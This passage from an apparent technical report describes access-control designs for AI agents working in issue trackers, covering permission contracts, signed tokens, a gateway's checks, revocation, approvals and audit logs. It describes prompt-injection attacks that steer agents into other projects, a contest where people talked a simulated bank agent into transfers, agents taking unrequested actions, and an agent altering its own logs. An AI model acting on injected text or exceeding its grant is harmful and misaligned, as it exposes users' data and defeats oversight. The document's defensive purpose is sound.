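To isolate the effect of withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. PORTICO then refused all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed them all. PORTICO also executed none of the writes attempted through an old handle in six further cases, while the other version executed all six.

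These results confirm that PORTICO works as designed. They do not measure how often an agent would misuse a leftover permission in ordinary work, because the reuse was built into the tests.

The broader tests, mostly with the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, give a better idea of how much limiting permissions reduces task completion. In 37 coding tasks, each repeated five times, PORTICO completed 87% of the runs, compared with 97% for an unrestricted agent. A version that never granted permissions beyond the initial set completed only 21%. An agent that starts with narrow permissions therefore needs a workable way to request more, or it will be unable to do most of its work.

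In 17 scenarios with tempting but forbidden resources, the unrestricted agent broke the contract in every run and PORTICO never did. The same contract determined what PORTICO blocked and what counted as a violation, so PORTICO's lack of violations is less surprising than it looks. Both agents completed all 14 tasks on real Python projects, including Flask and Requests, without a violation. In 42 supplementary combinations of task and model, PORTICO succeeded in 31 and the version without withdrawal succeeded in all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to contracts that closed too early or offered no way to renew a permission, and to models that did not ask again.

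PORTICO also hides options that the agent cannot currently use. Another comparison version showed them but enforced the same rules, and it also executed no forbidden actions. The protection therefore comes from refusing forbidden actions, as it does with the filtered tool lists of GitHub and Atlassian. Hiding options reduced refused attempts from 84 to 67 in one set of tasks but increased them from 39 to 48 in another.

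A tracker already records events that could end a grant. When the PAY ticket moves to "In review", the gateway can withdraw the agent's access to both projects. The agent may move the ticket itself, but ending its own access early does little harm. Restoring access should require a person, such as a reviewer who sends the ticket back.

### The Open Agent Passport result

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a much larger test of fixed rules, this one on payments. It presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification for a signed document that lists an agent's permitted actions and limits. Before every tool call, the agent's software runs a piece of code called a hook, which has a policy engine check the call against the passport. If the engine is unavailable, the hook denies the call. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, not counting the client's network delay.

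The test was a public contest with a cash prize, in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into making transfers. Under a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded, compared with none of 879 under a strict policy.

These figures provide little evidence about whether the check can distinguish a forbidden payment from a permitted one. The permissive policy let the agent pay any recipient up to a high limit, and the strict policy did not permit it to pay anyone. Contestants also chose which level to attack, so the two groups may have differed.

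In a follow-up, *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) made a fairer comparison by replaying 4,371 attacks from the contest on 14 models, with and without the check. At the three levels where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others, the models made 140 forbidden transfers in 76,842 runs without the check, or about 0.2%. With the check, they made none in 69,297 runs, while 25,370 payments went through. The check therefore blocked forbidden transfers without stopping the agent from doing its job, but there were far fewer to block than the 74.6% suggests. Two of the 790 attack sessions behind these runs accounted for half of the forbidden transfers.

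The result covers one payment tool in a simulated bank. It also depends on the agent's software always calling the hook and not being compromised. The contest did not test these assumptions, because contestants could only chat with the agent through a web page. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the reference software.

### Tokens tied to an agent or to one action

A thief elsewhere cannot use a permission in CapScope's records, but an ordinary token sent to a server works for anyone who presents it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes tying the token to a verified agent identity. The token names the agent, the service and the limits of the grant. The service can send the agent a random string and accept the token only if the agent's software signs the string with the agent's private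 key. That key stays in a wallet, a separate program that the model can instruct but cannot read. Someone who found the token in a leaked settings file could not use it without the key.

Subramanian and Sengupta, of Accenture Labs, illustrate the proposal with a travel booking but report no experiment. In their example, agents first receive tokens for holding seats and rooms, and receive tokens for paying only after the user approves the plan. Verifying identity does not stop a prompt-injected agent from misusing the authority it was granted, because the wallet is still signing for the right agent.

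As with Biscuit, a service that verifies tokens by itself still has to learn about revocations. Subramanian and Sengupta generally prefer an online check despite the delay. One alternative they give is to use tokens that last about five minutes.

Coetzee (2026), in *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)*, goes further and ties a token to one declared action. The declaration consists of a tool, its parameters and a target. The token contains a digest of it, roughly:

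*digest* = SHA-256(label, {tool, parameters, target})

SHA-256 turns any data into a short value, called a digest, that changes if the data changes. When the agent makes the call, the enforcement point recomputes the digest from the actual call and refuses the call if the two digests differ. A token for posting one particular comment on PAY-212 could not post different text there, or the same text on PAY-213. The token should also expire within seconds. Both sides have to put the declaration into exactly the same form before computing the digest, and Coetzee warns that a mismatch fully bypasses the authorisation.

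The main question is who declares the action. An agent that has already read injected text may declare what the attacker wants and receive a valid token for it. Coetzee acknowledges that a valid token does not mean the declared action is wise. Nobody can declare the comment before the agent reads the ticket, because its content depends on what the agent finds. The design fits best where a person approves a draft, because the issuer can then tie the token to the exact text that person saw.

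*AgentCap* (2026) combines several of these ideas. Its signed token specifies one agent, action, resource and declared intent, and its gateway also checks whether the token has been revoked and how many calls remain. A delegated token keeps the same action and resource, and it cannot allow more calls or expire later than the original. With those conditions alone, an agent with twenty writes left could give twenty to each of three sub-agents, so the gateway would need to keep one count for all the tokens together, as it does for macaroons.

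None of these designs is an adopted standard. Coetzee's is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards. It expires on 20 January 2027 and, according to its notice, should be cited only as "work in progress". A company could use the ideas in its own gateway, but it shouldn't expect Jira or Linear to accept such tokens.

### Who decides what a task needs

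CapScope and PORTICO each enforce a grant that someone or something else has chosen. CapScope relies on a model's prediction of what the task needs. That prediction was too narrow in two of CapScope's failed repairs, and it can be wide enough to allow an attack. PORTICO relies on a contract, and when Santos-Grueiro deliberately added the wrong file to one, PORTICO allowed the violation that followed. In one audit of the contracts, eight templates covered all 70 episodes, but Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write or whether two authors would agree on them.

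This omission is common. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers, including those on PORTICO and the Open Agent Passport. The enforcement mechanisms all assumed an honest policy author, and the papers did not address mistakes in writing the policy. In one paper, agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%. Rashidi found no access-control paper that addressed this problem. A narrow grant would presumably prevent some of these actions, such as an edit in another project, but not an unrequested comment within PAY.

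The decision is easier for a tracker than for a whole repository. A developer who asks an agent to fix PAY-212 has already named the project, and the actions vary little from one ticket to the next, so ordinary code can fill in a template without using a model to predict anything. The code should take the project from the developer's request and never from the ticket's text, which an outsider may have written. Otherwise, it could add the payroll project to the grant just because a ticket mentions payroll.

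Some tasks will need more than the template allows. CapScope's design lets a user approve one additional permission, although this feature was off in the experiment. Starting with too few permissions is usually better than starting with too many, because a refused request shows what is missing, while an unnecessary permission may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. If developers keep approving the same permission, the team should revise the template before they lose patience and give the agent a broad token.

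### From the agent's software to the tracker's server

CapScope and the Open Agent Passport check calls in the agent's own software, so, like Invariant's Guardrails, they miss calls that a script or a thief makes directly to Jira with the agent's token. Santos-Grueiro says PORTICO's tests did not cover connectors to online services. The experiments therefore don't show how well these methods would work with a tracker.

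*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises tool calls away from the agent's machine and keeps credentials in a broker, so the agent's machine holds no secrets. The system also verifies which person sent each message. According to the paper's evaluation, this blocks impersonation that a policy based only on the action would miss.

A company could adapt the main ideas from CapScope and PORTICO to its gateway as follows.

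| In the agent's software | At the tracker's gateway |
|---|---|
| Permission for a file or folder | Permission for a project or ticket |
| A separate set of permissions for each sub-agent | A separate token for each sub-agent |
| A ceiling fixed before the agent reads the project | A grant recorded before the agent reads the ticket |
| Withdrawal when the tests pass | Withdrawal when the ticket changes status, or when the workflow reports that a step is over |

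The translation takes some work. A file's path shows its folder, but the gateway may have to look up a ticket's current project because people can move tickets. The gateway also can't tell sub-agents apart if they share a token. When the workflow reports that a step has ended or a new one has begun, it must use a credential that the agent does not have.

Withdrawing a grant is also less exact when actions take effect in a remote system. PORTICO's guarantee requires a check immediately before each action takes effect. Once a gateway has passed a comment to Jira, it may be too late to stop the comment, even if the grant ends a moment later.

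Server-side checks cannot replace the local ones, since neither the gateway nor Jira can see an agent open a file on the developer's computer.

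## What a gateway must check on every request

The systems described so far leave the tracker's credential with different holders and limit it to units of very different sizes.

| Case | Who holds the credential | Narrowest unit of access | What controls writes | Failure or gap seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server with an account-wide token | The user's own setup | The account | The user's approval of each call, if still switched on | Private data in a public pull request |
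| GitHub App installation token | The software that runs the agent, or the agent | One repository | A permission for each kind of object, such as issues | An issue in a public repository outside the token's list |
| Atlassian's MCP server | The agent's client | The projects open to the account | One write scope for Jira | Internal data in an outsider's ticket |
| Linear app user | The agent's server | One team | Scopes | No limit to one project within a team |
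| GitLab composite identity | GitLab's platform | Projects open to both the person and the agent | The lower of two roles | Access grows as administrators enable the agent in more projects |
| Asana's MCP server | The user's client | One workspace, since version 2 | The user's own rights | Possible exposure of another tenant's data |
| mcp-atlassian | The company's copy of the server | The projects open to the account | The account's permissions | Callers without credentials, files written to any folder |
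| GitHub Agentic Workflows | A separate job that starts after the agent stops | One issue for writing, the read token's repositories for reading | Staging, counts and target checks | A private file in a permitted comment |
| Fly.io's macaroons | Whoever has the token | One machine or volume | Caveats | Customers rarely narrow their own tokens |
| CapScope | The harness | One file or folder | Separate permissions for each agent | 3 of 75 attacks succeeded |
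| PORTICO | The layer between model and tools | One file | Permissions that end with a step | Contracts that closed too early |

The last column mixes demonstrations, incidents and experiments that have little in common, so it can't be used to rank the systems. Rashidi found that even research papers almost never compare isolation designs with capability designs on a shared benchmark.

Most of the attacks used a valid credential and exploited a missing check on the request itself, such as which ticket it named or who could read the text it posted. A gateway therefore needs only a few steps to check the token but many more to check the request.

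### The checks in order

A gateway in front of Jira could handle each request roughly as follows. A `require` that fails ends the request and logs a refusal.

```text
handle(request):
    token = authenticate(request.token)
    grant = load_grant(token.grant_id)
    require now < token.expiry
    require not grant.revoked
    require token.audience == THIS_GATEWAY

    tenant = grant.tenant
    call = parse(request)
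    if call.is_search:
        call.query = limit_to(grant.projects, call.query)
    for id in call.object_ids:
        require look_up(tenant, id).project in grant.projects

    require call.action in grant.actions
    require every field in call.fields is in allowed_fields(grant, call.action)
    for place in call.destinations:
        require allowed(grant, place)

    if call.is_write:
        require reserve_writes(grant, call)
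    if needs_approval(grant, call):
        require use_approval(grant, call)

    result = execute_once(call)
    response = filter(result, grant)
    log(token.agent, grant.human, grant.id, call, "allowed")
    return response
```

The gateway takes the tenant from the grant because two customers' trackers may both contain a ticket called PAY-212. A company's private gateway has only one tenant, but a vendor's shared gateway has to identify the tenant before it looks anything up.

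The `parse` step turns the agent's request into a fixed structure. The gateway should then build a new request for Jira from that structure instead of forwarding what the agent sent. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a 2023 advisory from Australia's ACSC and the US agencies CISA and NSA, recommends decoding inputs before any access check and making sure the rest of the application decodes them the same way. Otherwise the gateway might check one ticket number while Jira reads a different one from the same text.

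The order of some steps doesn't matter, but approval belongs near the end so that a reviewer doesn't have to read a comment the gateway would refuse anyway. The write limit comes after the checks on the ticket and the action, so a mistaken request doesn't use up one of the twenty writes.

### Object-level authorisation

`look_up` performs the object-level check. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks broken object-level authorisation first in its list of API risks. Under its guidance, reproduced in Netrunsecurity's *OWASP API 2023*, an API that receives an object's ID and acts on that object should check that the user may perform that action on it.

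In one of OWASP's examples, a carmaker lets drivers unlock and start their cars by phone. The app sends the vehicle's identification number, but the API never checks that the vehicle belongs to the logged-in driver, so anyone who knows another car's number can unlock it. ACSC, CISA and NSA link flaws of this kind to the exposure of more than 800 million personal financial files in 2019, including bank statements and mortgage documents.

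An older name for the flaw is insecure direct object reference. According to Auth0's *How Fine-Grained Authorization Solves Critical API Security Risk*, the name changed because it wrongly suggested that the problem was the ID rather than the authorisation check.

The same mistake is easy to make with a project. Suppose the agent sends this request:

```json
{
  "action": "comment",
  "project": "PAY",
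  "issue": "50417",
  "text": "Fixed in the latest build."
}
```

Before passing on a comment, the gateway must look up the issue in Jira and check that the token's grant covers the project it belongs to. Checking the request's `project` field is not enough, because the agent fills it in and injected text can lead the agent to name any project. Suppose an agent with a valid token sends a comment for issue 50417, which is in the payroll project, but the `project` field names a project that the grant covers. A gateway that compares only this field with the grant will pass the comment on. Jira needs only the issue number to find the issue, so the comment will appear in payroll if the gateway's own key can write there.

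A ticket's key also doesn't reliably show which project the ticket is in, because people move tickets and Jira normally keeps the old key working as a link to the new location. If someone has moved PAY-212 to the payroll project, a gateway that checks only the prefix will let an agent limited to the PAY project open a payroll ticket.

An object's ID tells the server what to load and nothing about who may load it, as Flavio Copes' *Enforce object-level authorization* puts it. Copes recommends making the permission part of the database query. For a tracker, the query could be:

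```sql
SELECT id, title, status
FROM issues
WHERE id = ? AND tenant_id = ? AND project_id = ?
```

The query takes the ticket ID from the request and the tenant and project from the grant, so it returns nothing if the ticket is in another project. Only the tracker's maker can write this query. A gateway in front of someone else's tracker has to fetch the ticket and read its project before deciding whether to allow the request, which takes an extra call and leaves a short gap between the check and the write.

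*API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* also suggests random IDs that nobody can guess. ACSC, CISA and NSA recommend them too, but say they should not serve as security capabilities. Random IDs would help little in a tracker, where tickets have consecutive numbers that people paste into chats and commit messages.

MCP tools need the same check. Xygeni's *Broken Object Level Authorization (BOLA / IDOR)*, the documentation for a code scanner, treats an ID among a tool's arguments as an object's ID, and does the same for the variable parts of an MCP resource's address. A resource is data that a client reads without calling a tool, so a gateway that checks only tool calls could leave a second way to read the same ticket.

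OWASP lists authorization errors in actions separately from those in fields. A caller may reach an operation that should be closed to them, such as inviting an administrator, or may use a permitted operation to change a field they shouldn't control. In OWASP's example, a host on a rental site is allowed to accept a guest's booking, but the API also accepts a new total price in the same request, so the host can charge the guest more than agreed. A request to change a Jira ticket's status can likewise include a new assignee or security level. The gateway should keep a list of permitted fields for each action and refuse any request that contains others.

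### Tracker features that reach beyond a project

Trackers let people work across projects, so a request that starts from a PAY ticket can take an agent outside PAY through several ordinary features. How these features work varies by product and administrator settings.

| Feature | How it reaches beyond PAY | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Search | It can return tickets from every project the gateway's key can open | Limit the query to PAY and check each result |
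| Linked and parent issues | A ticket may show the titles of tickets elsewhere, and a new link affects both tickets | Look up both tickets, and remove outside ones from responses |
| Moves | The ticket gets new readers, or comes within the agent's reach | Require permission in both projects |
| Bulk edits | One request can name tickets in several projects | Look up and count every ticket, and refuse the whole request if one fails |
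| Attachments | A file may have an ID of its own | Look up the ticket it belongs to, limit its size, and never fetch it from an address the agent supplies |
| Mentions | The tracker may email the comment to the person named | Look up the name, and allow only people who can already open the ticket |
| Webhooks | They send later events to another server | Refuse to create or change them |
| Automation rules | They act later, often with authority of their own | Refuse to create or change them, and review those that already exist |
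| Assignment to another agent | It starts a program with different permissions | Refuse unless the grant names that agent |

When a gateway limits a search to one project, it must put the agent's whole condition in brackets before adding its own. Suppose the agent asks for tickets that are open or urgent, and the gateway just adds "and in PAY" at the end. Jira's query language applies "and" before "or", so the results would include open tickets from every project. The gateway should also recompute the total returned with the results, since a count of matching payroll tickets can reveal something even without their titles.

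When an agent links two tickets or makes one the parent of the other, the gateway must check both, but it can easily check only the one being edited. ldamoredev's personal notes, *Broken object level authorization*, give the example of a project member who attaches a task from another project. A bulk request also needs a check for every object in it, according to the same notes.

Bulk requests can defeat a write limit as well. OWASP describes a login service that allows three requests a minute but accepts many login attempts in each one, so an attacker can try far more than three passwords. If the gateway counted requests, a single bulk edit could change 500 tickets and use only one of the twenty writes. The gateway has to count each ticket changed as a write, and reserve all the writes a request needs before making the first change.

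The gateway must check that an agent has permission in both the source and destination projects before allowing it to move a ticket, because a move can change who can read the ticket. If an agent could move tickets from payroll into PAY, it could read them there. Moving a ticket out of PAY may show its comments and attachments to everyone in the other project.

To check a mention, the gateway may have to look up people and teams that the agent isn't allowed to list. GitHub requires its workflows to do this lookup in the trusted job that performs the writes, and forbids giving the agent's job any credential for it. A mention can also start another agent, as it does in Linear, so the gateway should handle mentions of agents separately from mentions of people.

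If the PAY agent can assign a ticket to another agent or mention it in a comment, injected text can use the second agent's authority, which may include access to payroll, without obtaining the PAY agent's token. The gateway should allow the assignment or mention only if the PAY agent's grant names the second agent and the workflow gives that agent a grant no wider than the PAY agent's. The workflow may be unable to limit the second agent this way when another company runs it with its own standing credential. In that case, a person should assign the ticket.

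Automation rules keep running after the grant ends. An agent could create a rule at 10:10, lose its token at 10:15, and still have every new ticket copied to another project for months. The gateway can simply refuse requests to create rules, but existing rules can also give a permitted write effects that the grant doesn't allow. Moving a ticket to "In review" might trigger a rule that emails the customer or closes a linked ticket elsewhere. Only the status change passes through the gateway, so someone has to review the rules and webhooks in PAY before giving an agent access, and again when they change.

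### Eight requests under the PAY grant

Suppose the gateway issues a token for the PAY grant at 10:00 that expires at 10:30, and the developer revokes the grant at 10:15. The gateway looks up the grant on every request and treats searching as a form of reading.

| Time | Request | Result | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:01 | Read PAY-212 | Allowed | The lookup finds the ticket in PAY, and the grant includes reading |
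| 10:03 | Search for "timeout" without naming a project | Allowed, with results from PAY only | Limit on the search |
| 10:05 | Comment on issue 50417, with the project given as PAY | Refused | The lookup finds the issue in payroll |
| 10:08 | Comment on PAY-212 | Allowed, as write 1 of 20 | Object, action, fields and write limit all pass |
| 10:09 | Move PAY-212 to the payroll project | Refused | The grant does not include moves between projects |
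| 10:11 | Create an automation rule that copies new PAY tickets elsewhere | Refused | The grant does not include automation rules |
| 10:13 | Set PAY-212 to "In review" and assign it to another agent | Refused | The assignee field is not on the list for a status change |
| 10:16 | Read PAY-212 again | Refused | Revocation |

The gateway could have refused the search at 10:03. Narrowing it to PAY is more convenient, but the agent might then conclude that nobody in the company has seen the bug before, so the gateway should label the results as covering only PAY.

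When an agent requests a payroll ticket it lacks permission to access, the gateway should give the same answer as for a ticket that does not exist. Otherwise, an attacker could use injected text to make the agent try ticket numbers one by one and learn which payroll tickets exist. The gateway can still log the real reason for the refusal.

Two checks would stop the move at 10:09. Even if the grant allowed moves, the destination check would refuse payroll.

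At 10:13 the gateway could have ignored the assignee and changed only the status. Refusing the whole request is better, because the agent would otherwise report that it had handed the ticket over. If the gateway explains the refusal, the agent can resend the status change without the assignee.

The refused requests don't count toward the agent's twenty writes, so an agent stuck in a loop could send thousands of them. The gateway therefore also needs a limit on requests per minute. OWASP advises developers to write tests for their authorisation checks and not to deploy a change that breaks those tests. These eight requests would be a reasonable start.

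### How quickly revocation takes effect

The result at 10:16 depends on how the gateway checks whether the grant has been revoked. A self-contained token carries the grant and a signature, so the gateway can verify it without querying a central database. This is fast and still works if the database fails. But revocation doesn't change the token, so a gateway without a list of revoked tokens will accept it until it expires. The alternative is a token that only points to a record on the server. Revoking the grant changes that record, and the gateway sees the change at its next lookup.

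Lookups take time, so a gateway may cache the result. If an agent makes *r* calls a second and revocation takes up to *d* seconds to reach the gateway, the agent can make up to *r* × *d* further calls. At two calls a second, the delays compare as follows, before any other limits apply.

| Arrangement | Longest delay | Further calls |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token that nobody can revoke | 3,600 seconds | 7,200 |
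| 30-minute token that nobody can revoke | 1,800 seconds | 3,600 |
| Lookup with a 30-second cache | 30 seconds | 60 |
| Lookup on every request | None | None, apart from calls already under way |

The limit of twenty writes still applies to all of these if the gateway keeps the count. But nearly all of the 7,200 calls could be reads, which is probably enough to copy every ticket in an ordinary-sized project.

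Even with a self-contained token, the gateway must still check its count of writes before each new one, and it can check for revocation in the same step. A sensible compromise is to cache the grant for reads and look it up again for each write. Revocation then stops writes immediately, and under the PAY grant, successful writes add at most twenty lookups.

The gateway also needs a rule for when it can't reach the record. Refusing every request interrupts the agents whenever the database fails, but accepting them lets a revoked agent continue until the database recovers. Refusing is clearly better for writes, since a comment can wait. For reads, the gateway might use a cached answer until it expires after 30 seconds, then refuse.

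Revoking the grant does not affect the gateway's Jira key. If that key has leaked, somebody has to replace it in Jira as well.

### Approval for one exact call

The PAY grant requires no approvals, but a public reply in HELP needs an approval tied to its exact text. If the approval covered the reply tool in general, the agent could get approval for a harmless apology and then send something else.

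*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examines how 15 systems ask for approval while an agent is running. Most ask about single commands or calls, but ChatGPT Actions, the interrupt function in the agent library LangChain and the default mode of a tool called mcp-guardian tie approval to the tool in general rather than the specific command. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, an agent can ask for approval when its own confidence falls below a threshold. This may catch honest uncertainty, but an agent following injected text may be quite confident, so the gateway should use the grant to decide when to ask.

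*Agenra* (2026) presents a language for authorising agents' calls in which each approval, called a permit, records the operation, the arguments in order and a reference to each value. A call uses up its permit even if the tool then fails. If the agent produces the same text again under a new reference, it needs a new permit, presumably because identical text can come from a different source. *Agenra* includes a theorem that every protected call must match an unused permit from the same task, and that no permit covers two calls. The theorem assumes that every call passes through the checker and that the checker handles calls one at a time.

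A gateway can store each call that needs approval, as *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes. The system saves the tool's name, the parameters and the objects they refer to, and sends the reviewer a request. The agent receives a reference number and can go on with other work. If the reviewer approves, the system runs the saved call, so the agent cannot change it. If the reviewer rejects it, the agent receives the reason.

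For a reply to a customer, the saved call should include who will be able to see the reply. The customer may add a colleague from another company to the request while the draft is waiting, and the reviewer has not approved showing the reply to that person. Some products also let reviewers edit a draft before approving it. The edited version is a new call, so the gateway should save it and tie the approval to the edited text.

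*Agent-First Tool API* proposes resuming a suspended request "from the exact suspension point", which is risky if the earlier checks do not run again. A reviewer may take two hours, and by then the grant may have expired or been revoked, or the ticket may have moved to another project. The gateway should keep the request's parameters fixed but repeat the checks when it resumes.

Many approvals would therefore arrive after a 30-minute grant had expired. The gateway could give the grant a short extension that covers only the approved call. This adds little risk as long as revocation still cancels the extension, because the reviewer has seen the text. A rejected draft should still use up its reserved write. Otherwise an agent could keep sending new drafts until a tired reviewer approved one.

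### The gap between check and write

Even without approval, some time passes between the lookup and the write. If a colleague moves PAY-212 from PAY to payroll during that gap, the gateway's comment may end up in payroll. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The gap usually lasts a fraction of a second, so an honest colleague will rarely trigger the race.

Longer gaps cause vulnerabilities. Rashidi cites a flaw in versions of Claude Code before 1.0.111, which could run code from an untrusted project before the user had accepted the trust dialog. Only two of the 39 papers in that survey deal mainly with such races. Rashidi also observes that researchers study races and threats to MCP separately, although both involve a program acting on state it has not properly validated.

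*Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on race conditions in agents, describes a countermeasure in which a model rewrites the user's request before the agent sees it. The new version favours single steps that are safe to repeat and includes an instruction to confirm the current state immediately before acting. An agent may ignore this advice, but the gateway can implement it in code.

The best remedy is to have the tracker check the condition and make the change in one operation. Some APIs accept a version number with an edit and reject the edit if the object has changed since that version. Where a tracker has no similar feature, restricting the gateway's key can provide much of the same protection. If the key belongs to a service account that can open only PAY, Jira will reject the comment once the ticket is in payroll, however recently the gateway checked. A gateway with a key for all of Jira lacks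 this protection and can only repeat the lookup just before the write, which leaves less time for the ticket to move but doesn't rule it out.

In GitHub's safe outputs, the write job also repeats a check at this point and must abort if it is about to act on an issue other than the one it has authorised. Before the workflow reuses the issue through which people steer a run, it must confirm that the number is valid, that the item exists in the workflow's own repository, that it is an issue and not a pull request, and that it is still open. A gateway that acts on a stored ticket number could usefully make the same four checks.

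The write limit also has a race condition. Suppose the agent has used nineteen of its twenty writes and sends two comments at once. If the gateway checks the count for both requests before increasing it for either, it will allow both, and the agent will have made twenty-one writes. The gateway has to check and increase the count in a single operation, which is why the pseudocode reserves writes before it executes anything.

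### Retries

Jira may post a comment for the gateway, but the network may lose the confirmation. If the agent tries again, the ticket gets two identical comments. To prevent this, the agent's software gives each intended write a request ID and sends the same ID when it retries. The gateway stores the reserved write, the approval and the result under that ID, so a retry returns the stored result and does not count as another write. If the same ID arrives with different text, the gateway should refuse the request.

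A crash after the gateway sends the comment but before it stores the result is difficult to handle, because the restarted gateway can't tell whether Jira posted the comment. If the gateway included the request ID in the comment, it can search the ticket for that ID and post again only if it finds no match. *Agenra* avoids the uncertainty by counting every attempt as a use, even a failed one. That is safer where a duplicate would do harm, such as a second refund, but it may be stricter than necessary for a comment on a bug.

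Status changes need request IDs too, because repeating one is harmless only if the ticket's status hasn't changed since. Suppose an agent moves a ticket to "In review" and a reviewer sends it back to the developer. If a delayed retry of the agent's request arrived a minute later, the ticket would return to review with nothing fixed.

### What the gateway returns and records

Jira's reply may contain much more than the agent asked for, such as email addresses, linked tickets or the names of everyone watching. *API 03:2023* describes services that return whole records and rely on the app to hide what the user should not see, so anyone who calls the service directly gets everything. Agents usually call the service without such an app, and the model may read the full reply. OWASP recommends returning only specific fields, and as few as possible. For PAY, the title, description, status and comments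 may be enough. The gateway must apply the same filter to error messages and to replies to writes, because some APIs return the whole ticket after every edit.

Each request should leave a record, including reads and refusals. The refused comment at 10:05 might produce this one:

```json
{
  "time": "10:05:12",
  "request_id": "r-0193",
  "agent": "payments-fixer",
  "human": "developer-18",
  "grant": "7f3a",
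  "action": "comment",
  "object": "50417",
  "project_claimed": "PAY",
  "project_found": "PAYROLL",
  "decision": "refused",
  "deciding_check": "object lookup"
}
```

The gateway should log the project that the lookup found, because the ticket may have moved to another project by the time anyone investigates. It should not log tokens, and a digest of the comment is usually enough to match it with the text in Jira. For writes, the gateway should add an entry before it contacts Jira and complete it afterwards, so that an incomplete entry after a crash identifies a write to investigate. The agent must have no access to the log, since it could otherwise alter the record of its own actions or read about projects outside its grant.

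ACSC, CISA and NSA recommend raising alerts when someone tampers with requests, and establishing a baseline of normal traffic so that unusual behaviour stands out. They note that "forbidden" and "not found" errors often occur when someone tries a range of IDs. A single refusal like the one at 10:05 may only mean that the agent misread a number, but thirty in a minute for consecutive ticket numbers justify revoking the grant before anyone has found the cause. If the alarm was false, the developer can issue a new grant in seconds.
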